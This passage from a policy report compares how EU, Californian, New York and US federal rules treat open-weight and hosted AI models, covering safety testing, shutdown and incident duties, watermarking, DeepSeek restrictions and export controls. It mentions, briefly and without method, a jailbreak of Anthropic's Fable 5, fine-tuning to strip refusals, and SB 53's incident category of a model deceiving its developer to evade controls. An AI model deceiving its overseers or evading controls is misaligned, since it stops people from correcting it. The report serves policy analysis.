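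The high threshold still has a good justification. Williams and colleagues point out that regulating all of the thousands of downstream developers, from individuals to multinationals, could be impractical and stifle innovation. They expect that rules will have to require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification. Article 55 arguably does so already for models with systemic risk, because it requires developers to consider how people will use the model. A developer that tests only the safeguarded version of a model it plans to publish has not seriously assessed those risks.

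### The July 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It leaves the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and the systemic-risk threshold unchanged, but adds a prohibition that shows how EU lawmakers handle a continuing duty when the developer no longer controls the model.

Since December 2, 2026, Article 5 has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers open-source systems because the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not extend to prohibited systems. It applies to a provider if the system is intended to generate such material. It also applies if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, "without requiring significant technical modification",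 and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

The preamble adapts the duty of correction to the form of release. Providers that keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, could follow up and report cases of misuse. Other corrective measures need only be reasonable given the system's distribution strategy, such as an open-source release. Open developers therefore still have a duty to correct, but lawmakers require less of them because they can do less. They also still have the duty to prevent such images before release. How much this will require of developers of open image generators is uncertain, because a court or regulator would have to decide whether a short round of fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification".

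Another provision, Article 25(4), could be harder for open developers to meet. It requires anyone whose model forms part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The article exempts open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models. A host knows its business customers and can include these terms in their contracts, but a developer of open weights may not know which hospital or recruitment company has downloaded its model. This difficulty is still some way off because the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

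The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the office becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can inspect business premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a company runs a chatbot on its own model, the office will usually supervise both. If another company builds a chatbot on downloaded weights, national authorities will usually supervise the chatbot, while the office supervises the original model. This division means that no single authority oversees everything built on an open model, though it does not make the law more lenient.

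### Enforcement against developers in Europe and abroad

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate models itself and request that developers restrict, withdraw or recall them. A developer that publishes weights could withdraw them only from its own download page. Models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

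The Code's early signatories included companies that mainly host their models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Mistral, a French company known for open weights. Meta, then one of the largest publishers of open weights, refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse to sign are still subject to the Act, and signing does not prove compliance, since the Omnibus preamble confirms that the codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, but this leniency ended in August 2026.

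The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, including Chinese and American developers with no European office. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before release if its model is hosted, or is open and poses systemic risk. *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* lets the authorities address this representative instead of the developer. The representative must resign and inform the AI Office if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, which may give the Commission an early warning.

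The arrangement works only if the developer appoints a representative. If it uploads a large model and ignores the Act, the Commission can fine it but may find no European assets to collect from. A foreign host that wants European customers has more to lose, because it must keep serving them to earn money from them. A publisher that earns nothing in Europe has little reason to fear exclusion from the market, and its weights may continue to circulate there even if it is excluded.

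### Equal duties and unequal control

The EU AI Act shows that AI rules can cover open-weight models. Releasing a model can trigger duties under the Act, and the open-source exemptions don't apply where the potential harm is greatest. A developer of a large open model must evaluate it, assess its risks and document the results, just as a host must. These requirements can do the most good before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish.

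The claim that AI rules bind hosted services more tightly holds better after release, when hosts can perform duties that publishers of open weights mostly cannot. It also holds better for smaller models, whose developers have to provide less documentation if they release the weights openly. Modified copies widen the gap, because most people who modify a model have no provider duties. But not every gap favours open releases, because the Act's thresholds also exempt many hosted models from testing for systemic risks.

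Even for large models, Articles 53 and 55 do not set a higher standard for publishing weights than for offering the same model through an API. This equal treatment falls short of the principle that a less reversible release should need more evidence. The Commission could come close to a higher standard through interpretation, since a proper risk assessment of an open model would have to cover the model without its safeguards. Whether developers must provide that extra evidence depends on how strictly the Commission reads their assessments.

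## US state laws and duties that assume continuing control

Some duties make sense only if a developer still controls its model after release. The EU AI Act keeps such duties for large open-weight models and lets regulators decide how strictly to apply them. US state lawmakers, above all in California, have had to decide in the text of their bills how these duties apply to open-weight models. For example, a duty to be able to switch a model off effectively bans open-weight releases unless lawmakers exempt them, in which case it binds only hosts. Small differences in how a law assigns a duty can therefore make it far stricter or far more lenient for open developers than for hosts.

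Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that some proposals would burden open developers more than closed ones, even if the wording treated both alike. Their examples included liability for harm that other people cause with a model, and requirements to mark a model's output as AI-generated. A publisher of weights can do little to prevent that harm or keep the marking in place. The argument is sound, but lawmakers can adjust such duties before passing them, and California's legislature has often done so.

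### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a bill on the most advanced AI models, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The final text applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down promptly.

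An early draft of SB 1047 required a developer to keep the ability to shut a model down until it could make a "positive safety determination". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis defines this as a determination that the developer can reasonably exclude the possibility that the model has a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. This requirement came close to the reversibility principle, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to shut the model down.

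Lawmakers later dropped the determination and narrowed the shutdown duty. In the final text, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a model, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and all "derivatives" that the developer controlled. Derivatives included both modified and unmodified copies. The shutdown duty therefore did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so it did not effectively ban open-weight releases. Other duties applied more broadly.

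| Duty in the final SB 1047 | Copies that mattered |
|---|---|
| Ability to carry out a full shutdown | Those the developer controlled |
| Security against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those the developer controlled |
| Reporting safety incidents within 72 hours | The model itself and copies the developer controlled |
| Testing for the risk of critical harm | All, including modified copies |
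| Reasonable care to build in safeguards | All, including modified copies |
| Reasonable care to make harmful actions traceable to the model | All, as far as reasonably possible |
| No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | All, including modified copies |

If Larkfield had published a model covered by the bill and a stranger had then spent $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals, Larkfield would not have had to shut down the stranger's copy or report what happened to it. But before the upload, the bill would have required Larkfield to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards. Larkfield also could not have published the weights if they posed an unreasonable risk of enabling a critical harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

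SB 1047 applied the same prohibition to hosted models as to open-weight releases. But a host can stop customers from removing safeguards, or at least see them trying, so modified copies pose less risk. In practice, the bill would therefore have required stronger evidence for releasing a model's weights than for offering it as a hosted service. This brought SB 1047 closer to the reversibility principle than the EU AI Act is, even though the bill had no special rule for open weights.

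Bommasani and colleagues' objection applies here, since an open developer would have been responsible for what strangers might do to its model. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, responsibility would have passed to the person who modified a model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded a computing threshold, initially 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for almost every modified copy.

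The bill limited that burden in several ways. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody would misuse the model. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a rough test of marginal risk. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $10 million for a $100 million training run. The heavier burden on open developers mostly reflected a real difference in risk. The duty to make harmful actions traceable is harder to defend, because a publisher can do little to stop others from removing identifying marks from a file they can edit.

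SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to cut off the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped some copies that the developer no longer controlled, but only those in very large installations. Someone running a copy on a few rented machines would have stayed well below the threshold.

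Newsom's veto is weak evidence about whether the bill would have affected open and hosted models differently. Tran (2025) reports in *Governing Frontier AI* that Newsom objected to a blanket restriction on all applications of frontier AI and thought the bill did not fit the pace of technological change. Both objections concern the bill's general approach and would apply equally to hosted and open models.

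### What SB 53 requires before and after release

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It followed a report by experts he had convened after the veto. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, dropped the shutdown duty, and the enacted law does not contain one. A 2025 version required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in an emergency, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that it did not require them to keep that ability.

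SB 53's main duties before release apply when a developer "deploys" a frontier model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Uploading weights for download clearly counts, since people can then copy and modify them. The law therefore avoids the gap in China's Interim Measures.

Two thresholds determine a developer's duties under SB 53. The first is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Larkfield's large model, at 3 × 10^25 operations, would be subject to the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but not to SB 53. The Swiss model Apertus would need about 14 times its estimated training computation to reach California's threshold. The threshold excludes many open-weight models, but it also excludes hosted models trained with the same amount of computation.

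The second threshold is annual revenue of more than $500 million, above which most of the reporting duties apply. Tran explains that it is meant to put the heaviest duties on the companies with the most powerful and potentially riskiest models. But revenue is a poor guide to the danger of an open-weight release, because a publisher can give a highly capable model to millions of people and earn little from it, whereas a host earns money from each customer. The threshold could therefore exempt a small open developer from these duties even if its model were as dangerous as a large company's. Meta and Google exceed the threshold however they release their models.

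Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts when it deploys one, such as the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them and a way to contact the developer. A developer above the revenue threshold must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, and must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages such risks. A publisher of weights can do all of this as easily as a host. Even the framework's section on protecting weights from theft concerns only weights that the developer has not released.

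SB 53 restricts releases less than SB 1047 would have. A large developer must follow its own framework, but no separate rule forbids it from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The drafters removed SB 1047's ban on such releases, which open developers could have obeyed, as well as a control duty that they could not have carried out for published copies.

After release, a developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds, and a developer that releases open weights would have difficulty discovering most of them.

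| Incident | How a host could learn of it | How a publisher of weights could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft or alteration, leads to death or injury | Signs of intrusion in its own systems | The same signs, but only before publication |
| A catastrophic risk becomes actual harm | News of the harm, checked against its records of use | News of the harm, with little evidence of which model was involved |
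| Loss of control of the model causes death or injury | Logs of what the model did | A report from whoever ran the copy |
| The model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk | Observation of its service and internal use | Observation of its own copies only |

A harm counts as catastrophic only if it is on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The developer would probably hear about a harm that large, but might not know that its own model was involved. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. As under the EU's Code of Practice, a publisher that never discovers an incident misses no deadline. SB 53 reduces this problem a little by letting members of the public report incidents too. A hospital under attack could alert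 the state without waiting for a developer, although it might not know which model the attackers had used.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended Act drops the prohibition and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

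New York's shorter deadline makes its law stricter than California's for hosts but adds little for open-weight models. The abandoned prohibition would have mattered more for open-weight models because it applied at release.

### The exemption for open licences in AB 1856

California's clearest exemption for open developers comes from AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, a law about operating systems. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025 as part of a package of child-safety laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children*, 2025). From January 2027, the operating system must ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account. It then sends apps the user's age group, one of four, without the user's name (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1856*, 2026).

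This duty was written with Apple and Microsoft in mind, and they can meet it because they maintain their systems centrally and already have a process for setting up accounts. Many versions of Linux, a family of open-source operating systems, come from volunteers or small non-profits and may have no central accounts. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) adds that the law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to a system or app. Open-source groups warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in states with such laws.

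Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who wrote the law, introduced a revision in February 2026. As amended, the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 1856* (2026) does not treat a person as an operating system provider if they distribute a system or app under licence terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software". The bill also excludes software components not offered to consumers as stand-alone apps, and it limits the duty to ask for ages to systems with an account setup feature.

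The last of these changes ties the duty to what a developer can do. A system without accounts has no natural point at which to ask for an age, so its maker has no duty. The licence exemption goes further because it also covers open-source systems that have accounts and could ask. It is also broader than the EU AI Act's exemption for open models, since a distributor can charge for support without losing it. The licence exemption depends on the rights users receive, which only roughly indicate whether the distributor could perform the duty.

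It is less clear whether the exemption covers commercial products with open parts. Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age verification law* discusses SteamOS, an operating system from the game company Valve that combines Linux with a proprietary store. Valve could remain subject to the law even though most versions of Linux would be exempt. The exemption also appears only in the definition of an operating system provider, so someone who offers an open-source app through an app store could still have the separate duties of an app developer.

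The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the exemption but not the bill as a whole. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, EFF objects to the bill's expansion of age checks, which the group opposes for everyone because of their effects on speech, privacy and anonymity. The exemption for open developers does not help users who depend on systems the bill still covers.

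The Assembly gave the revision, AB 1856, final approval on August 27, 2026, by 69 votes to none. Two weeks later Newsom signed 13 child-safety bills. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) lists age assurance among their subjects but doesn't name AB 1856. The revision has probably become law. Under California's constitution, a bill passed by the legislature becomes law unless the governor vetoes it in time. If Newsom did veto it, the original duty will apply to open-source systems from January.

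Bommasani and colleagues were writing about AI models, but their argument also describes AB 1043 well as it stood before the revision. The revision reversed the imbalance. According to Slater, Colorado took a similar approach in its own age-assurance law. Slater would base duties on what each party actually knows and controls.

### Companion chatbots and their operators

Lawmakers can also leave out open developers without writing an exemption, by placing a duty on whoever runs a service. SB 243, which Newsom signed in the same 2025 package, does this for companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing social or emotional conversation. It applies to the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users they are talking to an AI if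 they could otherwise think it is human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take breaks and must take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

SB 1119, one of the bills that Newsom signed in September 2026, also limits children to one hour at a time and two hours a day on companion chatbots, unless their parents change the limits. Operators must assess risks to children, provide parental controls and undergo independent audits. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the law.

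Almost all of these duties require an account, a clock or a way to contact a parent, none of which a file of weights has. Under both laws, as under China's Interim Measures, the duties fall on a business that builds a companion app, not on a company that only publishes the model. The business probably still has these duties if the model runs entirely on the user's phone, because it makes the app available and can build a timer into it.

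Both laws therefore bind only hosts and app makers, contrary to the pattern that worried Bommasani and colleagues. The gap this leaves is fairly small for this harm, since most children who use companion chatbots probably use ready-made apps. A teenager who installs a model and sets it up as a companion has no operator to enforce the limits, but doing this takes some technical skill and a suitable computer.

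### Watermarks, licences and download sites

The effect of the California AI Transparency Act of 2024 on open developers depends on how a court reads the law. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users or visitors. These providers must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate, offer users a visible label, and supply a free tool for detecting that content.

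A host can add the mark on its own servers before the user receives the picture. In an open release, marking may be a separate step in the accompanying software. The first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion worked this way, and users could remove the watermark by deleting a line of code. Developers can instead train a model to embed the mark in the images it produces, but determined users may be able to remove this behavior with further training.

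The Act also requires a provider that licenses its system to include a contract term obliging the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden mark. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. These duties suit a negotiated contract between two companies but fit badly with an open release, where the publisher may not know who has downloaded the model and where common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable.

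The Act's effect on open releases depends on who counts as a licensee, which its wording does not settle. If everyone who downloads a model is a licensee, the Act bans the publisher of a popular image generator from releasing it under an ordinary open-source licence. If only companies with negotiated contracts are licensees, the duty hardly affects open releases and falls mainly on companies that license closed systems. It is also unclear how a publisher would count the monthly users of copies that it cannot see. Bommasani and colleagues' warning about watermarks is well founded on the first, stricter reading.

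In 2025 lawmakers added a duty for sites that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download. From January 2027, these sites must not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required marks. The rule can have some effect even if a model's publisher does not control every copy, because the platforms it covers, such as Hugging Face, can check a model's documentation, act on complaints and take down files. But it applies only to knowing violations, and a platform may host thousands of modified copies without testing whether each one still adds the marks.

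California went further on September 30, 2026, when Newsom signed bills that strengthen the Act and prohibit deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The deletion ban applies to the person who removes the watermark, so it does not depend on the developer's control of the model. It may be hard to enforce against someone at home who turns off watermarking in an image generator they downloaded years ago, because the resulting pictures carry nothing that identifies the model or its user.

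## Government action in 2025 and 2026: hosted models restricted, open weights left available

Three episodes from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what governments do when a particular model worries them, which the wording of a law does not show. Italy cut off DeepSeek's chatbot, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the White House set up safety reviews that left out open-weight models. People could still download open-weight models throughout. But the reasons differed from case to case, and only some support the claim that governments go easier on open releases.

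### Italy's order against the DeepSeek chatbot

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, as a free chatbot and as weights that anyone could download. Eight days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante rejected this answer and on January 30 ordered an immediate limit on their processing of Italian users' data, which in effect barred them from serving people in Italy.

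The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities restrict or ban a company's handling of personal data. The order therefore concerned what DeepSeek did with people's messages and account details, not what R1 could do.

Other governments took milder or narrower steps. South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in February 2025, though existing users could keep using it and the website stayed open. The app returned to Korean stores in April, after DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful and asked them to consider removing it. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek's services from government use, which they could do without any power over DeepSeek because an employer controls its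 own equipment.

R1's weights stayed on Hugging Face under a licence that allows commercial use. Microsoft had begun offering the model through its Azure cloud service the day before the Italian order. An Italian company could therefore keep using R1, on its own machines or through an American host, without sending DeepSeek any data.

Although the Garante restricted the service and not the weights, the case is poor evidence that regulators favour open releases. The privacy complaint does not apply when someone runs R1 on their own computer, because no data goes to China, so the Garante had no privacy objection to the weights themselves. If an Italian firm served R1 to the public and mishandled its users' messages, the GDPR would apply to that firm.

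The R1 case is better evidence of a practical limit on what restricting a hosted service can achieve. If the authorities had feared that R1 could help people write malicious software, an order against the chatbot would have done little to prevent it, because people could still download the model.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the exclusion for published material

The United States came closer to regulating weights directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights would have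 required a licence, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

The rule excluded weights that a developer had published. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since controlling them would have achieved little. BIS explained that open-weight models were then less capable than the leading closed ones, and it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the more practical reason that nobody can contain a model's global distribution after publication. That is a good argument against controlling published weights, but not against checking models before their weights are published.

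The category covered transfers of weights, so a foreign customer would not have needed a licence to use a closed model through an API. The exclusion was therefore not an advantage over hosted services. The rule would have restricted a developer that wanted to give a private copy of its model to a foreign partner or install one in a foreign data centre.

BIS never enforced the category. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, saying the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The rule therefore shows how one administration reasoned about open weights, but not how the restriction would have worked.

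An older exclusion in the EAR survived the rescission. Under § 734.7, most unclassified technology and software falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on an open website. Harvard Law Review connects this exclusion with the First Amendment value of free access to information. The exclusion suits scientific papers, since a government gains little by requiring a license to export something any foreigner can read in a library. It works less well for dangerous models, because publishing the weights ends export control over them and cannot be undone.

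It is less clear how far the exclusion protects the upload itself. The weights are unpublished technology until they are uploaded, so BIS could in theory tell the developer that it needs a licence. The developer would probably argue that this restrains publication, which American courts rarely allow. The question does not arise for a hosted model, because its weights stay private.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

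On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was open to the general public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, had a more limited release, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

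The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a small group of countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review finds the choice of regulation odd because the restriction applied to foreigners from every country and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served.

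A jailbreak, or way around Fable 5's safeguards, had prompted the order. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found the jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive told the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out two conflicting accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

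Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did GPT-5.5 and every open-weight model.

Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly eased the restriction, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Reddie notes that the recipients included major American companies and government agencies. The restriction on general access ended later in the summer. On August 4, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available.

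The episode shows how much control a government has over a model with a single host. With one letter on a Friday evening, the government took the model offline worldwide, and later decisions restored it. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in early June, the same letter would have stopped Anthropic from serving the model, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using it.

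Governments may also act sooner when they can undo a restriction, because they need less evidence to impose it. If the Commerce Department overreacted to the jailbreak, it could correct the mistake in weeks, though with some harm to Anthropic and its customers. Officials might therefore restrict hosted models more often even if they believed open-weight models were just as dangerous.

The order is weaker evidence about how the government would treat an open-weight model of similar ability, because the government did not face that choice in June. It also did not restrict rival hosted models, and according to Rozenshtein, it reportedly had no plans to control others with comparable cyber capabilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Hostility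 towards Anthropic may explain the order as much as the fact that its model was hosted.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The order's legality depends on what crosses the border, or reaches a foreigner, when someone uses a hosted model. Rozenshtein discusses three possibilities, which differ in how many people a control would affect and whether it could extend to an open-weight model.

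| What might count as the export | People a control would affect | Main legal difficulty | Effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone sent a copy | Ordinary users never receive them | None, because of the exclusion for published material |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive such answers | The June letter named two models, not any kind of answer | Possible only where a US company hosts the model |
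| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has said that potential access is not a release of technology | None, because of the exclusion for published material |

The weights fit the EAR most easily because they are the technology itself. Under its rules on "deemed exports", a company that discloses controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. On this reading, the Commerce Department could have stopped Anthropic's foreign engineers from handling the weights. Rozenshtein points out that this might have excluded some of the people needed to fix the problem, and it would not have affected any ordinary customers.

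A more inventive legal basis is to treat the model's answers as exports. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. Attack instructions sent to a foreign user might therefore count as technology. But to justify a ban on the whole model, the Commerce Department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

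The government apparently took the position that access alone is enough to trigger export controls. Harvard Law Review views this as a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that being able to see a technology does not amount to a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code.

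The Commerce Department's best reply is that users can distil a model, so access gradually gives away the technology. This has some force, since Anthropic had disclosed the mass collection of Claude's answers. But the EAR leave the object code of ordinary software, the version that a computer executes, out of the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that a programmer wrote. It is hard to see why distillation should bring access to AI models under the rule when this slow and imperfect reconstruction does not bring object code under it.

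In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein treats the vote as a sign that legislators thought existing law did not cover such access. The AI Diffusion Rule could have given the Commerce Department a firmer basis for controlling the weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded it. Sanctions law extends to some cloud services, but it protects "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a model's answers.

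A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on June 23. The case lost most of its urgency when the government retreated, so the legal question may stay open until another order raises it.

China's October 2026 proposal would control transfers of weights, though leniently for open-source releases, and leave hosted access alone. The US Commerce Department did the opposite in June, when it restricted hosted access while the exclusion for published weights remained in force. The American approach departs further from the principle that releases that are harder to reverse should require more evidence, because it put the heaviest restriction on the form of access that was easiest to withdraw.

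### The testing framework presented on August 4

On June 2, ten days before the order on Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked officials to design a way to test the most advanced models before release. Liu (2026) describes the process in *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*. Security agencies build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before the models go to their first outside users, a group of "trusted partners".

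The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or permit requirement for new models, but developers do not treat the framework as optional. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. OpenAI delayed its latest tools while officials finished the framework. Developers also had good reason to cooperate after what had happened to Anthropic in June.

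White House staff presented the finished framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it, so outsiders know about it from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

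The framework excludes open models and also provides that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The second provision is reasonable, since a 30-day review would come too late once a model's weights are public. Excluding open models before publication is much harder to justify, because a developer can give government testers unpublished weights as easily as access to a hosted model.

If Larkfield were an American company with a state-of-the-art model, the government would ask to see it before Larkfield sold subscriptions, but not before it uploaded the weights. It is unclear from the reports how the government would treat a developer that planned to do both. A company could run a model as a closed service for a month and then publish the weights. If it announced that plan from the start, it might avoid review altogether. Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open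 weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

### Chinese models and the reported change of plan

The government did not plan to review Chinese open models, though some early headlines could suggest it did because they described an exemption for American open models. Ramkumar's report for the Wall Street Journal, which relied on people familiar with the matter, said only makers of closed American models were expected to submit them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported the same from its own sources, one of whom said Chinese developers have no reason to seek the US government's favor. A Chinese open-weight model is therefore outside the framework both because it is open and because it is Chinese, so ending the exemption for open models would not by itself bring in Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

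Officials had doubts about the exemption from the start. At the August 4 meetings, they told companies that the framework might later include open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day. On August 12, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include them. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), the plan could bring open models into the framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities. This would remove most of the difference in how the framework treats open and closed American models, at least before release.

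By December the White House had not confirmed the change. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on September 10 (Watson and Rinaldi, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Liu noted on October 9 that the public still had no definition of a covered model. Outsiders can safely conclude only that the framework excluded open-weight models in August and that officials intended to include the most capable ones.

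Two later initiatives do not fill the gap. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They included Meta and Nvidia, which have both published open weights, so the administration was willing to ask at least something of open developers. In October, a new federal task force began work under a 120-day timetable, which ends in February 2027 if counted from mid-October, and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incidents involving open releases may still go unreported, because a publisher may never hear of them.

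Several facts that would decide how far the framework favours open releases remain secret or unsettled:

- the test score at which a model becomes "state-of-the-art";
- whether an open model that reaches that score must now go through review, and on what date this began;
- whether government testers would examine an open model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it;
- what the government would do if a developer ignored a bad result and published the weights anyway.

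The last of these matters most. A host that releases a model against the government's advice can still withdraw it, and the June order suggests that the Commerce Department would try to force it to. For an open release, the review is useful only if a bad result stops the upload, which a voluntary process cannot guarantee.

Secrecy also makes the framework hard to correct. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the August preview, although Nvidia attended. A coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Officials can reasonably keep the cyber tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but this doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model.

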